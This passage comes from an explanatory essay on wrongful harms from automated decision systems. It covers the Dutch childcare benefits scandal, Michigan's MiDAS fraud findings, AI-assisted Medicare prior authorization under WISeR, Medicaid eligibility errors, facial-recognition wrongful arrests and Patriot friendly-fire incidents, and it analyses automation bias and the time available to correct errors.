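The Netherlands helps working and studying parents pay for childcare. Rules introduced in 2005 made the tax authority responsible for paying this benefit and parents responsible for the accuracy of the information behind it. After years of political concern about benefit fraud, stricter laws took effect in 2013 and 2014. According to *Erfenis van onrecht* (2025), a report by the Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen, the authority then treated even small administrative errors, including those made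 by childcare providers, as evidence of fraud. It stopped payments to thousands of parents and demanded back what they had already received.

The authority's benefits service used a risk classification model, software that scores cases so that officials can check those that look most likely to be wrong. A parliamentary inquiry, Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), studied this model and several other data-driven methods of looking for fraud. It concluded that structural failings in such methods had brought certain groups under suspicion more often, and that the government had violated people's rights to privacy and equal treatment. A risk score affects who gets checked, whereas Robodebt's software calculated the debt itself. Two parents who made the same small mistake could therefore face very different chances that an official would find it.

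Under another rule, the "all-or-nothing" approach to reclaiming money, parents who could not account for part of their childcare costs could lose the benefit for the entire year. For example, a mother might have childcare costs of €10,000, receive a benefit of €8,000, and be able to prove that she paid only €1,500 of her own €2,000 share. She would have accounted for 95% of the costs. Under a proportionate rule she would repay 5% of the benefit, or €400, but under the all-or-nothing approach she would have to repay the full €8,000.

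Hamer's committee uses a composite family to describe how such a demand can lead to children being taken from their parents. The tax authority demands €22,000 and stops the benefit, so the parents can't pay for childcare. One of them gives up work to look after the children while the other works extra hours. They argue about money, then separate and sell the house. The remaining parent asks the municipality for help, and a care worker who sees broken furniture and quarrelling children recommends taking the children into care.

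Real parents told similar stories. One mother, interviewed by a newspaper in 2020, had to repay €40,000 within two years. She became depressed, and when the authorities took her son into care, she had no contact with him for four months. Another parent told the committee that after the authority labelled her a fraudster, she also lost her housing and healthcare benefits, so she fell behind on rent and energy bills on top of owing the original demand.

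### Did the reclaims cause children to be taken into care?

Statistics Netherlands estimated that 2,090 children of affected parents, 3.1% of those it had identified, went into compulsory care between January 2015 and June 2022. Some of these children might have gone into care anyway, so the count does not show that the reclaims caused the placements. It also excludes placements that parents formally agreed to, sometimes under pressure. The justice ministry has a list of 3,532 children for whom a court authorised a placement, but without the dates nobody can tell how many placements came before the parents' trouble with the benefit.

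In March 2025 Hamer's committee gave a much stronger answer, concluding that for almost all the families it had spoken to, the affair had done so much damage at home that a child ended up in care. It thought these placements would probably not have happened if the affair's effects had been brought under control sooner.

Its main interview study covered 35 children and 61 parents from 70 families, and researchers also analysed 74 anonymised case files. About a quarter of the families had no significant problems before the tax authority demanded money. Slightly more than a quarter had problems they were managing, and a similar share had serious ones, such as addiction or domestic violence. The remaining families fit none of these categories, in a few cases because a child was already in care before the first demand.

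The evidence is most convincing for previously stable families with no earlier involvement with child protection, whose accounts show step by step how the debt led to lost work, conflict and then intervention. It is weaker for families who already had serious problems. The committee admits that it is hard to say whether their children would have gone into care anyway, which is hard to reconcile with its conclusion about "almost all" the families. The interviewees were also volunteers, so people who already blamed the reclaims may have been more likely to take part, and the study had no comparison group. The study gives good reason to believe that the reclaims led to some placements, but we can't use it to estimate how many of the 2,090 they explain.

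The committee also found that care workers often failed to analyse why a family was in trouble. If a worker took poverty and stress as signs of bad parenting, they were holding the harm from the tax authority's mistake against the parents. Some children believed for years that their parents had committed fraud or had chosen to give them up. The committee expects many of the effects on the children to last, including unfinished education and damaged relationships with parents and siblings.

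### Michigan's MiDAS

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, processed unemployment insurance claims and looked for fraud. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that it flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. It also searched claims going back another six years, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system*. Records described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* point to a data-import fault that often led the system to accuse people without all the information it needed.

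Many accusations also came from an averaging error much like Robodebt's. Suppose a worker earns US$3,900 in the first three weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits. Averaging her wages over the quarter gives US$300 a week, so she appears to have been working while claiming benefits. According to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), this kind of averaging accounted for 72% of the 6,872 findings the agency had overturned at that stage of its review. By then, the US Department of Labor had disallowed the practice.

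The usually quoted error rate of 93% comes from a first review of 22,427 cases decided automatically (Associated Press, 2017). A larger review by the Michigan Talent Investment Agency covered 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. Of these, 40,195 had been decided automatically, and the state reversed 85% of those automated decisions. A reversal means that the state had accused someone of fraud without enough evidence, but it does not always prove that the person was innocent, because in cases based on averaged wages the agency dropped the finding unless the employer supplied weekly figures.

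WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reports a total of about 44,000 reversals and US$20.8 million in refunds. Northern Express describes the case of Theresa Martin, who claimed benefits in 2013 while underemployed and then received a bill for almost US$9,000. The state later exonerated her. The refunds show little of what accused people lost while they waited.

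### Was it deference?

MiDAS fits the definition of uncritical deference best. In 40,195 cases, the agency let the program's finding stand as its own decision without anyone weighing the evidence. But human investigation did not solve the problem. The program flagged the other 22,589 cases in the larger review and referred them to investigators, and the published totals imply that the state later reversed roughly 43% of these too. The investigators may have trusted the program's flags too much, or they may have applied the same averaging rule themselves, but the totals don't show which.

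In Robodebt, the department as an institution deferred uncritically to the software. It already held people's own fortnightly declarations and had legal powers to get pay details from employers, but it acted on the averaged figure without using those powers. "Uncritical deference" doesn't describe the officials who knew of the legal advice and hid it, because they had no mistaken trust in the software to correct.

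People also deferred to one another. Cabinet approved a proposal that did not mention averaging, the Ombudsman accepted the departments' assurances, and ministers then cited the Ombudsman. The Ombudsman had seen contrary evidence in the 2014 warning, but he chose not to question the scheme's legality in his report. This resembles the strong form of automation bias described earlier, except that he deferred to a department rather than a machine.

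In the Netherlands, too, the clearest deference was to an institution. The Tweede Kamer found that administrative judges went along with public authorities too easily and ignored distressing cases they knew about. Its summary emphasizes these failures far more than officials' trust in risk scores.

### How much did the software matter?

Automation arguably mattered little. In 2015 the department ran a manual version of Robodebt, in which staff handled the cases but still relied on tax data to raise a debt when the recipient did not respond. The averaging rule could therefore produce false debts without an automated process. The online system later worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff. In the Netherlands, only one of the parliamentary inquiry's six conclusions is about the use of data. The others concern problems that a better algorithm would not have fixed,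 namely badly designed laws, the treatment of mistakes as fraud, weak legal protection, budget pressure and the conduct of members of parliament.

The argument against having an officer review every case is about scale. Robodebt's planners wanted to act on 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years. At the old rate of 20,000 manual reviews a year, that would have taken more than 43 years. In September 2016 the department began sending 20,000 notices a week, equal to the number of files it had previously reviewed in a year. The planned savings also depended on removing staff from the process, so the scheme would have been much harder to sell to a government looking for savings if every case had needed an officer.

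These views can be reconciled. Policy and the averaging rule explain why Robodebt's debts were so often false, and automation explains why there were so many of them. If averaging is wrong in 40% of cases, a department that applies it to 20,000 people a year creates 8,000 false debts a year, but one that applies it to 20,000 people a week creates that many every week. Automation also removed the officer who might have phoned the recipient and noticed the mistake.

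The argument about scale is weaker in the Dutch case because the all-or-nothing approach could turn a small error into a ruinous debt however officials found the error. The risk model may still have influenced which parents ended up with such debts.

### From accusation to late discovery

Despite these differences, the harm developed in a similar order in all three places.

| Stage | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | MiDAS |
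|---|---|---|---|
| Accusation | A discrepancy counted as a debt unless the recipient disproved it | The tax authority treated small errors as fraud | Software found fraud, often from averaged wages |
| Recovery of money | Benefit deductions, seized tax refunds, debt collectors | Benefits stopped and past payments reclaimed | Demands for repayment, with penalties |
| Secondary losses | New borrowing, lost savings, missed medical care, suicides | Lost jobs and homes, separation, children in care | Less well documented |
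| Late discovery | Averaging continued for five years after the first legal warning | Press investigations from 2018, government resignation in 2021 | Automatic decisions ended in 2015, mass reversals came in 2017 |

By February 2017, Michigan was delaying collection in unemployment fraud cases while an appeal was pending, according to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017). But the delay protected only people who appealed, and nobody had appealed any of the 62,784 penalties in the state's larger review. Someone who never receives an accusation, or doesn't understand it, can lose money by not appealing.

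The Australian case also complicates the earlier formula, in which a loss is reversible only if the time to notice an error (*D*) and the time to correct it (*C*) together fit within the correction window (*W*). Government lawyers noticed the problem with averaging before Robodebt began, and the public knew of it by January 2017, but the people who could stop the scheme did not act on what others had found. Most of the delay was therefore in *C*, and better error detection would not have shortened the delay much.

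The time available to correct a debt before it contributed to irreversible harm could be very short. Debt collectors pursued Rhys Cauzzo for about ten weeks before he died. If correcting his debt could have saved him, the department had to do it within those weeks. It continued averaging other people's incomes for almost three years after his death.

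## What is lost when care or benefits are wrongly refused?

A wrongly refused treatment often has to be corrected much sooner than a false debt, because the illness limits how long the patient can wait. The length of an appeal depends on letters, documents and reviewers' queues, and only a little on how fast the patient is getting worse.

Suppose a man breaks his hip, and his doctor thinks he will walk unaided again only if he has daily therapy for the next six weeks. His insurer's software rates the therapy as unnecessary, and a reviewer signs the refusal without reading the doctor's notes.

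| Day | The patient | The appeal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Therapy would do the most good | The insurer refuses to pay |
| 8 | He is losing strength in bed | The letter reaches him |
| 21 | He can stand but not walk alone | His doctor sends an appeal with the notes |
| 42 | The chance of walking unaided has gone | The appeal is waiting for a reviewer |
| 75 | Therapy can now help only a little | He wins |

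The refusal had to be corrected within 42 days, but correcting it took 75. His doctor knew from the start that it was wrong, so the delay, as with Robodebt, came from getting someone with authority to act. A rule that suspends decisions during an appeal can protect care a patient already receives, but it wouldn't have started this man's therapy.

### Indiana and Arkansas

Indiana had privatised and automated its welfare system. *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion article in The Contrarian, recounts how Omega Young, who had cancer, lost her benefits there because she missed a renewal appointment while she was in hospital. She won her appeal in 2009, the day after she died.

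Her cancer might have killed her whatever the state decided, so the case doesn't show that the refusal caused her death. But she was entitled to those benefits while she was ill, and winning could no longer help her. The mistake didn't require machine learning. She had missed the appointment, and the system cut her off for it, though anyone who asked would have learned where she was.

According to The Contrarian, Arkansas used an algorithm to cut disabled residents' home care, and a court struck it down years after the cuts began. Such a ruling can restore future hours of care but not past ones. There is especially little time to correct a wrongful cut to home care because people need the care at particular times of day. Someone who had no help getting out of bed last Tuesday can't use that help next month.

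### How Medicare's AI reviews work

Medicare, the US health insurance program for people who are over 65 or disabled, has traditionally paid for most procedures without requiring doctors to get permission first. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, began a six-year test of a different approach, called WISeR, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Provider Factsheet* lists the services included in the test, such as steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators, operations to fuse bones in the neck, and skin substitutes for wounds that won't heal.

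A different technology company handles approval requests in each state. GAO's *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), a decision by Congress's auditors, explains that doctors can ask for approval in advance or treat the patient first and then submit a claim. Doctors who treat first risk not being paid, because the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays. Software can approve a request by itself, but a clinician employed by the company must review every refusal.

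CMS pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the calculation starts from the average regional price of the refused service. A company gets at most one payment per patient for each service, and none if the refusal is later overturned. Terzo (2026), in *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review*, puts the share at up to 20% of the savings. *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, from the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, puts it at up to 25% and reports that CMS's actuary warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

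Suppose a service costs US$1,000 and the company's share is 20%. Ignoring other adjustments, the company earns US$200 for refusing the service and nothing for approving it. CMS lowers the payment if the company is slow or inaccurate, but according to EFF (the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group), low quality scores reduce it by only 5–10%, leaving the company at least US$180. It loses the full US$200 only if someone gets the refusal overturned, so the patient's financial protection depends heavily on her doctor's willingness to keep contesting it. CMS can also impose a corrective plan on a company that performs badly, or expel it, which may deter bad performance more than the pay cut does.

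### What the lawsuit disclosed

EFF asked CMS for records about WISeR in January 2026 and sued to get them (EFF, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief*, 2026). *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) introduces the first 1,000 or so pages of the records.

Virtix Health, the company responsible for Washington, refused more requests than it approved in the first three months. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New Report* gives an approval rate of 47% for a contractor in that state. The total number of refusals is less certain, because EFF counts more than 20,000 by two companies over those months, while Terzo, also citing the released records, attributes only 5,944 to two companies.

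The companies were supposed to answer within 72 hours, but they often failed to, and one request went unanswered for 83 days. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) reports that CMS required Virtix to submit a corrective action plan for missing the time limit. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters in which CMS challenged four of the six companies over problems such as backlogs and suspicious patterns of denials. About a month before the launch, Ohio's contractor, Innovaccer, told CMS that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request automatically until it was.

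CMS chose these services because it believed doctors overused them, so a high refusal rate doesn't prove that the refusals were wrong. Individual files are better evidence. KFF Health News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* includes the account of James Webb, a radiologist in Oklahoma, who recorded four times that a patient had no numbness and then received a refusal that cited numbness. A doctor in Arizona asked for an injection in a patient's neck and got a refusal that referred to the middle of the back.

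Doctors suspect that AI invented or garbled these details. The head of Oklahoma's contractor said he hadn't heard of any such errors, and a hurried person could have made the same mistakes. But if the companies followed CMS's rule, a clinician reviewed both refusals and let them stand even though the patients' notes contradicted them. If software did produce the errors, the clinician deferred to it uncritically, which the review was meant to prevent.

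Figures from Texas suggest that the reviewers don't always defer. Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites a Washington Post report that about 62% of requests there were approved at first, and 84% after physicians reviewed the rest. Physicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that were not approved at first (22 of every 38). This is weaker evidence against deference if the software had passed those requests on without recommending a refusal, because the physicians then had no machine judgment to resist.

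### The government's defence

CMS stresses in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* that WISeR enforces existing coverage rules and adds no new ones. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and discuss it with a reviewing clinician. Patients keep their right to appeal, and CMS audits the companies' decisions.

CMS also excludes emergency care and any service that would put patients at substantial risk if delayed. In effect, it tries to choose treatments that leave a long time to correct a wrong refusal, which is a sensible way to limit irreversible harm. It offers faster reviews for patients whose life or health a delay could seriously endanger, but the target for these is only one day shorter, at two days instead of three. The released records suggest that missed targets were a much bigger problem than the length of the targets.

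Not every refusal is a loss to the patient, because a review can also prevent irreversible harm. CMS warns that unnecessary procedures can cause bleeding and infection, and an operation to fuse bones in the neck can't easily be reversed. There was also reason to suspect abuse of some services. The health department's inspector general found that Medicare spending on skin substitutes had risen nearly 700% in two years, according to KFF Health News.

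This defence depends on keeping the list of services narrow. A June 2025 planning document that EFF obtained discusses adding more urgent services in later years, including cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances. An 83-day wait for a steroid injection means months of pain, but a delay that long could make treatment ineffective for some cancers.

GAO decided in May 2026 that CMS should have submitted WISeR to Congress before it took effect. According to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*, Senate Republicans then defeated an attempt to end the program, and CMS still plans to expand it.

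### Health that does not return

Richard Badalamente, an 88-year-old in Washington, had relied on steroid injections for his back since 2014. Each usually relieved the pain for about two years. Fu reports in *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers* that his doctor requested another in early February 2026. Virtix refused it, and he didn't get the injection until late April. While he waited, he went from one cane to two, and then to a walker. He was also his wife's main carer, and the pain made it harder to help her.

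Virtix told the newspaper that it issues decisions within "a few days" and that doctors sometimes cause delays by leaving out documents or appealing late. That may explain part of his wait, but the company's record with CMS makes it hard to accept as a general explanation.

The late injection could treat his remaining pain but could not restore the months he had lost. His case falls between the second and third rows of the earlier table of harms. If his mobility recovered fully, the lasting loss was a spring spent in pain, which is serious for a man of 88 with a wife to look after. If three months of moving less left him permanently weaker, the harm was greater, and it would be difficult to prove that the delay caused it.

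Other patients' conditions changed while they waited. Dorota Gribbin, a physician in New Jersey, told KFF Health News that one patient had gone to hospital for more expensive care by the time approval came for a back procedure. The harm that patients and doctors have described under WISeR is mostly prolonged pain and lost mobility. These accounts come from people who chose to complain, so they can't show how often delays did lasting damage.

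### Money and housing

Wrongful refusals also cause losses that aren't physical, most visibly when someone loses insurance altogether. Medicaid is the US health program for people with low incomes or disabilities. States hire companies to build the computer systems that assess who qualifies, and at least 25 states have hired the consulting firm Deloitte for this work. KFF Health News' *'I just wanted to give up'* investigated how these systems affect disabled people.

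Marie Noon, a Michigan woman with a rare inflammatory arthritis, takes eight medications a day, including one that helps her avoid a stroke. She lost her private insurance in 2025 and applied for a type of Medicaid for disabled people who work. For some disabled applicants, Medicaid should count only half of their earnings. If the limit were US$2,000 a month, a woman earning US$3,000 would therefore qualify. Michigan's system failed to register that Noon was disabled and refused her for earning too much.

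Noon's lawyer, Anastassia Kolosova, who got the refusal overturned, said the state already had the information it needed. If so, the state deferred uncritically to its software, since its own files contained the evidence against the refusal. Michigan's system checks applicants against eligibility rules, and the alleged fault was a misclassification, not a bad prediction by an AI model. Noon also found that the state workers she phoned knew nothing about the program she had applied to, so they couldn't have noticed if the software failed to apply its rules.

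While she was uninsured, Noon paid hundreds of dollars for prescriptions, and her doctor agreed to see her less often to keep her bills down. A refund could replace the money but not the missed appointments, any of which might have caught a problem early.

Deloitte said it had found no system anomalies that routinely caused Medicaid denials for disabled people, and that the states own the systems. Michigan's health department said it was not aware of any widespread problem with how its system handles disability. But there are signs of trouble beyond Noon's case. In 2024, in a class action over a Deloitte-built system, a federal judge ruled that Tennessee had violated federal law and the US Constitution. Deloitte was not a defendant, and the ruling doesn't show how common the fault is in Michigan.

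The harm a refusal does depends on what other resources the person has. Keith Magnuson, another Washington patient whose injection Virtix refused, offered to pay for it himself, had it in April, and is now free of pain. He told reporters he was lucky to be able to afford it. Robert Austin was living in his car in El Paso with his daughter in late 2022 when, according to The Contrarian, he applied for food stamps, cash assistance and Medicaid for her. They qualified, but Texas refused them, and legal aid lawyers traced the refusal to the state's automated system. He had already lost his home, but the benefits might have got them out of the car sooner.

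### People who give up

Noon said she couldn't count the times she had wanted to give up. She had a lawyer and eventually won, but someone without one might have given up after the first letter. A person who drops a valid claim loses the benefit and often the chance to have the decision corrected.

Some people give up without receiving a final refusal. Bill Curry, a cattle farmer in Oklahoma, had driven two and a half hours each way every quarter for a spinal injection. Under WISeR, he made an extra trip because he needed approval first, and then his clinic asked him to come again to fill out a form about how he felt. He hasn't gone, and he told KFF Health News that he might seek treatment in Kansas instead. If he stops having injections, official counts of denials will not include him.

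A study by Neprash and Barnett gives some idea of the total drop in care. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that they compared the six WISeR states with the rest of the country, before and after the launch. In the first six months, steroid injections for back pain fell by 15.0% from the earlier level, and the other affected services fell by 19.5%. A nationwide decline in these treatments can't explain the result, because the study compares changes between states.

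The researchers can't tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The fall includes patients who were rightly refused, patients who were wrongly refused, and patients who, like Curry, found the process too much trouble. It may also include some whose treatment was only delayed. If the people who gave up were mainly those with mild pain, the loss may be small. But exhaustion, illness and long distances also make people give up, and these obstacles can be worst for the patients who most need treatment.

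The payment rules make this group easy to overlook. When a doctor stops pursuing a valid request after the first refusal, the refusal stands, and the company can keep its share of the savings unless an audit finds the mistake.

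## How does a wrong match or target lead to arrest or death?

Someone the police arrest by mistake loses their freedom at once and may only then hear of the accusation, whereas a patient whose insurer wrongly refuses treatment usually has days or weeks to get the decision reversed. Several mistaken arrests in the United States began with facial recognition software. In war, soldiers operating missile defences have killed people on their own side after the system misidentified an aircraft.

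### What a facial recognition search returns

An officer gives the software a picture of an unknown person. The software converts the face into a list of numbers, compares it with the numbers for every photograph in a database, and returns the most similar faces in ranked order, each with a similarity score. A score of 93% means the software rated the two images as very similar, not that there is a 93% chance they show the same person, let alone that the matched person committed the crime.

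Facial recognition can give innocent people very high match scores. Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* describes a lawsuit over an arrest at a Nevada casino. A former security guard there swore that he received up to a dozen false alerts a day with scores of 100%. The casino's security director estimated that around 10% of alerts were false, while the guard thought it was closer to half.

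Even a very accurate facial recognition system produces false matches when it searches enough faces. Suppose a database holds photographs of 10 million people, the culprit is not among them, and the software wrongly matches his picture with one face in a million. The search will return about 10 candidates, all of them innocent. If the culprit is in the database and the search finds him, there will be about 11 candidates, and one picked at random has about a 9% chance of being guilty. The top candidate is more likely than that to be guilty, since a clear photograph of the culprit would normally score highest.

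These numbers are illustrative, and real error rates depend on image quality and on who is in the image. Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, cite studies that found more false matches for women, people of colour, the young and the elderly. Both work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which wants police to stop using the technology.

A bigger database is more likely to include the culprit, but it also includes more people who look like him. At the same error rate, a search of a billion faces would return about 1,000 innocent candidates. Most of them would live far from the crime, so a simple check of whether each candidate could have been there would clear many of them.

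### Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake ID cards to withdraw money from banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph from one of the fake cards through Clearview AI, a service that searches billions of pictures scraped from the internet. It returned a social media photograph of Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, over 1,000 miles away. West Fargo police did not think they had enough evidence to charge anyone, but they shared the result with Fargo police, who obtained a warrant. On 14 July, US marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint while she was babysitting.

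MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) reports that Fargo detectives wrongly assumed West Fargo had also searched for the woman in the banks' surveillance footage. A fraudster can put anybody's picture on a fake card, so even a perfect search using that picture would have identified someone who might have had nothing to do with the fraud.

Lipps's bank records showed that she was in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. They included a cigarette purchase there during the fraud in Fargo, according to Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work*. She also says in her lawsuit that she has a neck tattoo that the woman in the footage lacked. If so, a detective could have ruled her out by looking closely at pictures the police already had.

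Fargo denies that its detective relied on the match alone. Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match* reports that the city admits it had no written policy on facial recognition and gave its officers no in-house training in it. The detective appears to have compared the result with Lipps's driving licence and social media photographs, but this only rechecked the resemblance that the software had already found.

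Press accounts of her time in custody range from four to six months. Sottile's *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman* dates it from 14 July to 24 December, which is 163 days, or a little over five months. She spent about 108 of those days in Tennessee, which probably explains the four-month figure. PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months* also gives 98 days for Tennessee, because it counts to the day officials there said she was ready for transport, ten days before she left.

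The match may not account for all of her time in jail. Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* reports that part of her detention in Tennessee also involved unrelated probation violations. Her defence lawyer said she had fought extradition, and Fargo police say they can't tell whether the violations or the extradition fight kept her there so long. Neither explains the 55 days she then spent in North Dakota.

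Lipps says she lost her rented home, car, dog, health insurance and Social Security income, according to A&E's *AI Sent an Innocent Grandma to Jail for 5 Months* (2026). No court has yet ruled on these claims. She is suing for US$10 million, and Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit* (2026) reports that Fargo wants the case dismissed. Prosecutors dropped the charges against her but can refile them.

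### Jalil Richardson

On 2 April 2025, a man in Jacksonville, Florida, bought a car in a supermarket car park and later found out it was stolen. The sheriff's office ran surveillance footage of the seller through facial recognition software, which returned Jalil Richardson with a score of 85%. Richardson lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina. The buyer picked him out of a photo line-up, the buyer's brother did the same in a separate one, and a judge signed a warrant. Richardson found out about the warrant when he called the police to his home over an unrelated disturbance and they arrested him.

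His time cards showed that he was at work in Charlotte when the seller met the buyer. A phone call to his employer could have confirmed this before anyone asked for a warrant. Atlanta Black Star's *'I Lost Everything'* (2026), citing the television station WSOC, reports that police and prosecutors were not satisfied when his lawyer showed them the records. Prosecutors dropped the case in May 2026.

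Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* counts 33 days in jail in North Carolina and 53 in Florida, for a total of 86. Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him* quotes Richardson as saying 33 and 50, for a total of 83. Reports that mention only "more than 50 days" leave out the jail time in North Carolina.

Richardson lost his job while he was in jail, and with it the family's income. He says he also lost his home, his car and custody of two of his ten children. His wife said the family was staying with friends and the children were "scattered in different houses". He might get his job back and find another home, but his children won't get back the months they spent apart from him.

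### Why a line-up can't confirm a match

The sheriff's office replied that facial recognition was "one tool among many". In its statement, which Action News Jax's *JSO* reprints, the office points out that two witnesses identified Richardson and that two judges found probable cause to arrest him. The second judge did so after a hearing at which Richardson had a lawyer and the buyer identified him again. Nearly all of this corroboration depends on how Richardson looks.

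A line-up normally tests a suspect whom police found through other evidence, such as a fingerprint. If he is innocent, he has no particular reason to look like the culprit. But a face search picks people because they look like the culprit, so a witness may well choose the suspect even if he is innocent.

A witness might pick the real culprit out of six photographs 80% of the time. She might pick an innocent suspect with no special resemblance to the culprit about one time in six, so she is 4.8 times as likely to pick a guilty suspect as an innocent one. An innocent man found by a face search may look more like the culprit than the other five do, and she might pick him 60% of the time. She is then only 1.3 times as likely to pick a guilty suspect as an innocent one. If both suspects start with the one-in-eleven chance of guilt from the earlier example, the line-ups change it as follows.

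| Evidence so far | Suspect with no special resemblance | Suspect from a face search |
|---|---|---|
| Before any line-up | 9% | 9% |
| One witness picks him | 32% | 12% |
| A second witness picks him | 70% | 15% |

The percentages are invented, but any plausible numbers would leave a gap between the columns. A third identification, made in court, adds even less evidence, because the witness has already seen and chosen the suspect's photograph.

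The way police build line-ups makes this worse. They surround the suspect with "fillers", photographs of people known to be innocent who look like the suspect. If a face search picked the suspect because he resembles the culprit, the fillers will tend to look less like the culprit than he does. Richardson also complained that the other men in his line-up looked nothing like him. Yu and Wessler say that tainted line-ups contributed to at least seven of the wrongful arrests they know of.

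A match can also seem more reliable as people pass it on. Yu and Wessler describe how a bank investigator emailed a picture of a fraud suspect to a national mailing list, where somebody ran a face search and replied with the name of Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma. The investigator told police in one Maryland county that the name came from facial recognition. He told police in two other counties only that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the first county's case. Officers there could not tell from this that both accusations rested on one search by an unknown person. Williams spent six months in jail for crimes committed in a state she had never visited.

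Evidence that does not depend on appearance, such as work records or phone locations, is a much better test of a match. Some places now require more than a match and a line-up before officers can seek an arrest warrant.

### When police already have the contrary evidence

Finding such evidence does not always prevent an arrest, as Robert Dillon's case shows. After someone tried to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach in November 2023, a face search returned Dillon, a crabber who lived about 300 miles away, with a score of 93%. According to Law Commentary's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Linked to Facial Recognition Search*, Dillon told an officer who phoned him that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a distinctive scar from his hairline to his nose. Licence plate readers had not detected either of his vehicles in the county in the three days around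 the incident.

His lawsuit alleges that the officer left all of this out of the warrant application. If so, the judge could not weigh contrary evidence that the officer had seen. Dillon spent a night in custody, had to post bond and faced prosecution for months before the charges were dropped, as Hoodline's *AI mix up in Jacksonville Beach slaps Pinellas sheriff* (2026) reports. The officer became a corporal in December 2024, according to ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026).

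The Nevada casino case is an even clearer example of strong automation bias, in which someone sees contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway. The casino's software matched Jason Killinger with a man the casino had banned. Killinger was carrying a valid driving licence in his own name, but the arresting officer suggested that he might have conspired with an employee of the state licensing agency to get it. A detective later watched video of the banned man and saw that he was not Killinger.

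Police can also arrest the wrong person after a *correct* match. The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) describes the case of Nick, a supermarket assistant manager in Jacksonville. Someone took photographs of him from the internet and sent them to an undercover officer posing as a child. The software correctly identified him from the photographs, so more accurate software would not have helped him. Deputies charged him with trying to entice a 13-year-old. He had to live apart from his children, one of them seven months old, and the case cost the family US$45,000.

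### How many wrongful arrests are known?

In April 2026, Yu and Wessler listed 14 people whom US police had wrongfully arrested since 2019 because of false facial recognition results. By June, the ACLU had counted at least 15, including Richardson. In September, Clare Garvie of the Policing Project knew of at least 16, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*.

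The true number is probably higher than 16 errors in seven years. Wessler told A&E that police often don't tell defence lawyers or judges that they used the technology, so some people may never learn why they became suspects. How often the searches go wrong is unknown, because nobody has published a comparable count of searches or correct arrests. Even if the technology solved thousands of crimes, a check taking a few hours could have prevented most of the arrests described here without losing any correct match.

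### When the output is a target

Patriot is an American missile-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar. It uses preset criteria, not machine learning, to label each one friendly, unknown or hostile based on its position, speed, electronic emissions and response to an identification signal. In automatic mode it can fire without a human decision, though an operator can stop it.

Kahn and colleagues recount that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot missile system misclassified coalition aircraft in two incidents that killed three people. In a third friendly-fire incident, a Patriot battery was mistaken for an enemy missile system.

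The Defense Science Board, which advises the US defence department, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It blamed a series of human and machine failures, and found that the system's displays, software, protocols and operating philosophy did not suit the mission. The Army preferred the automatic mode because it was faster, and critics faulted its training for relying on "rote drills" over judgment. Patriot had done well in the 1991 Gulf War, which gave crews a reason to trust it.

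Later researchers put more weight on that trust. One wrote that the operators showed "an unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". In some of the incidents, the system was in a semi-automatic mode and a person approved firing on a misidentified target. Whether the operators were biased depends on what they could have checked in the time they had. If they had no realistic way to check, the uncritical deference was mainly the Army's, since it chose the procedures and the training.

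### Acting before checking

In both settings, the correction window for the first irreversible loss closes when someone acts on the output. A later check can shorten a wrongful detention, but it can't return the days already spent in jail or undo a death.

Checks after an arrest can also be slow. Fargo's detective learned of the evidence in Lipps's favour on 12 December, but Lipps stayed in jail for another 12 days. The police chief said the county had no easy way to tell his department when someone the police wanted was in custody.

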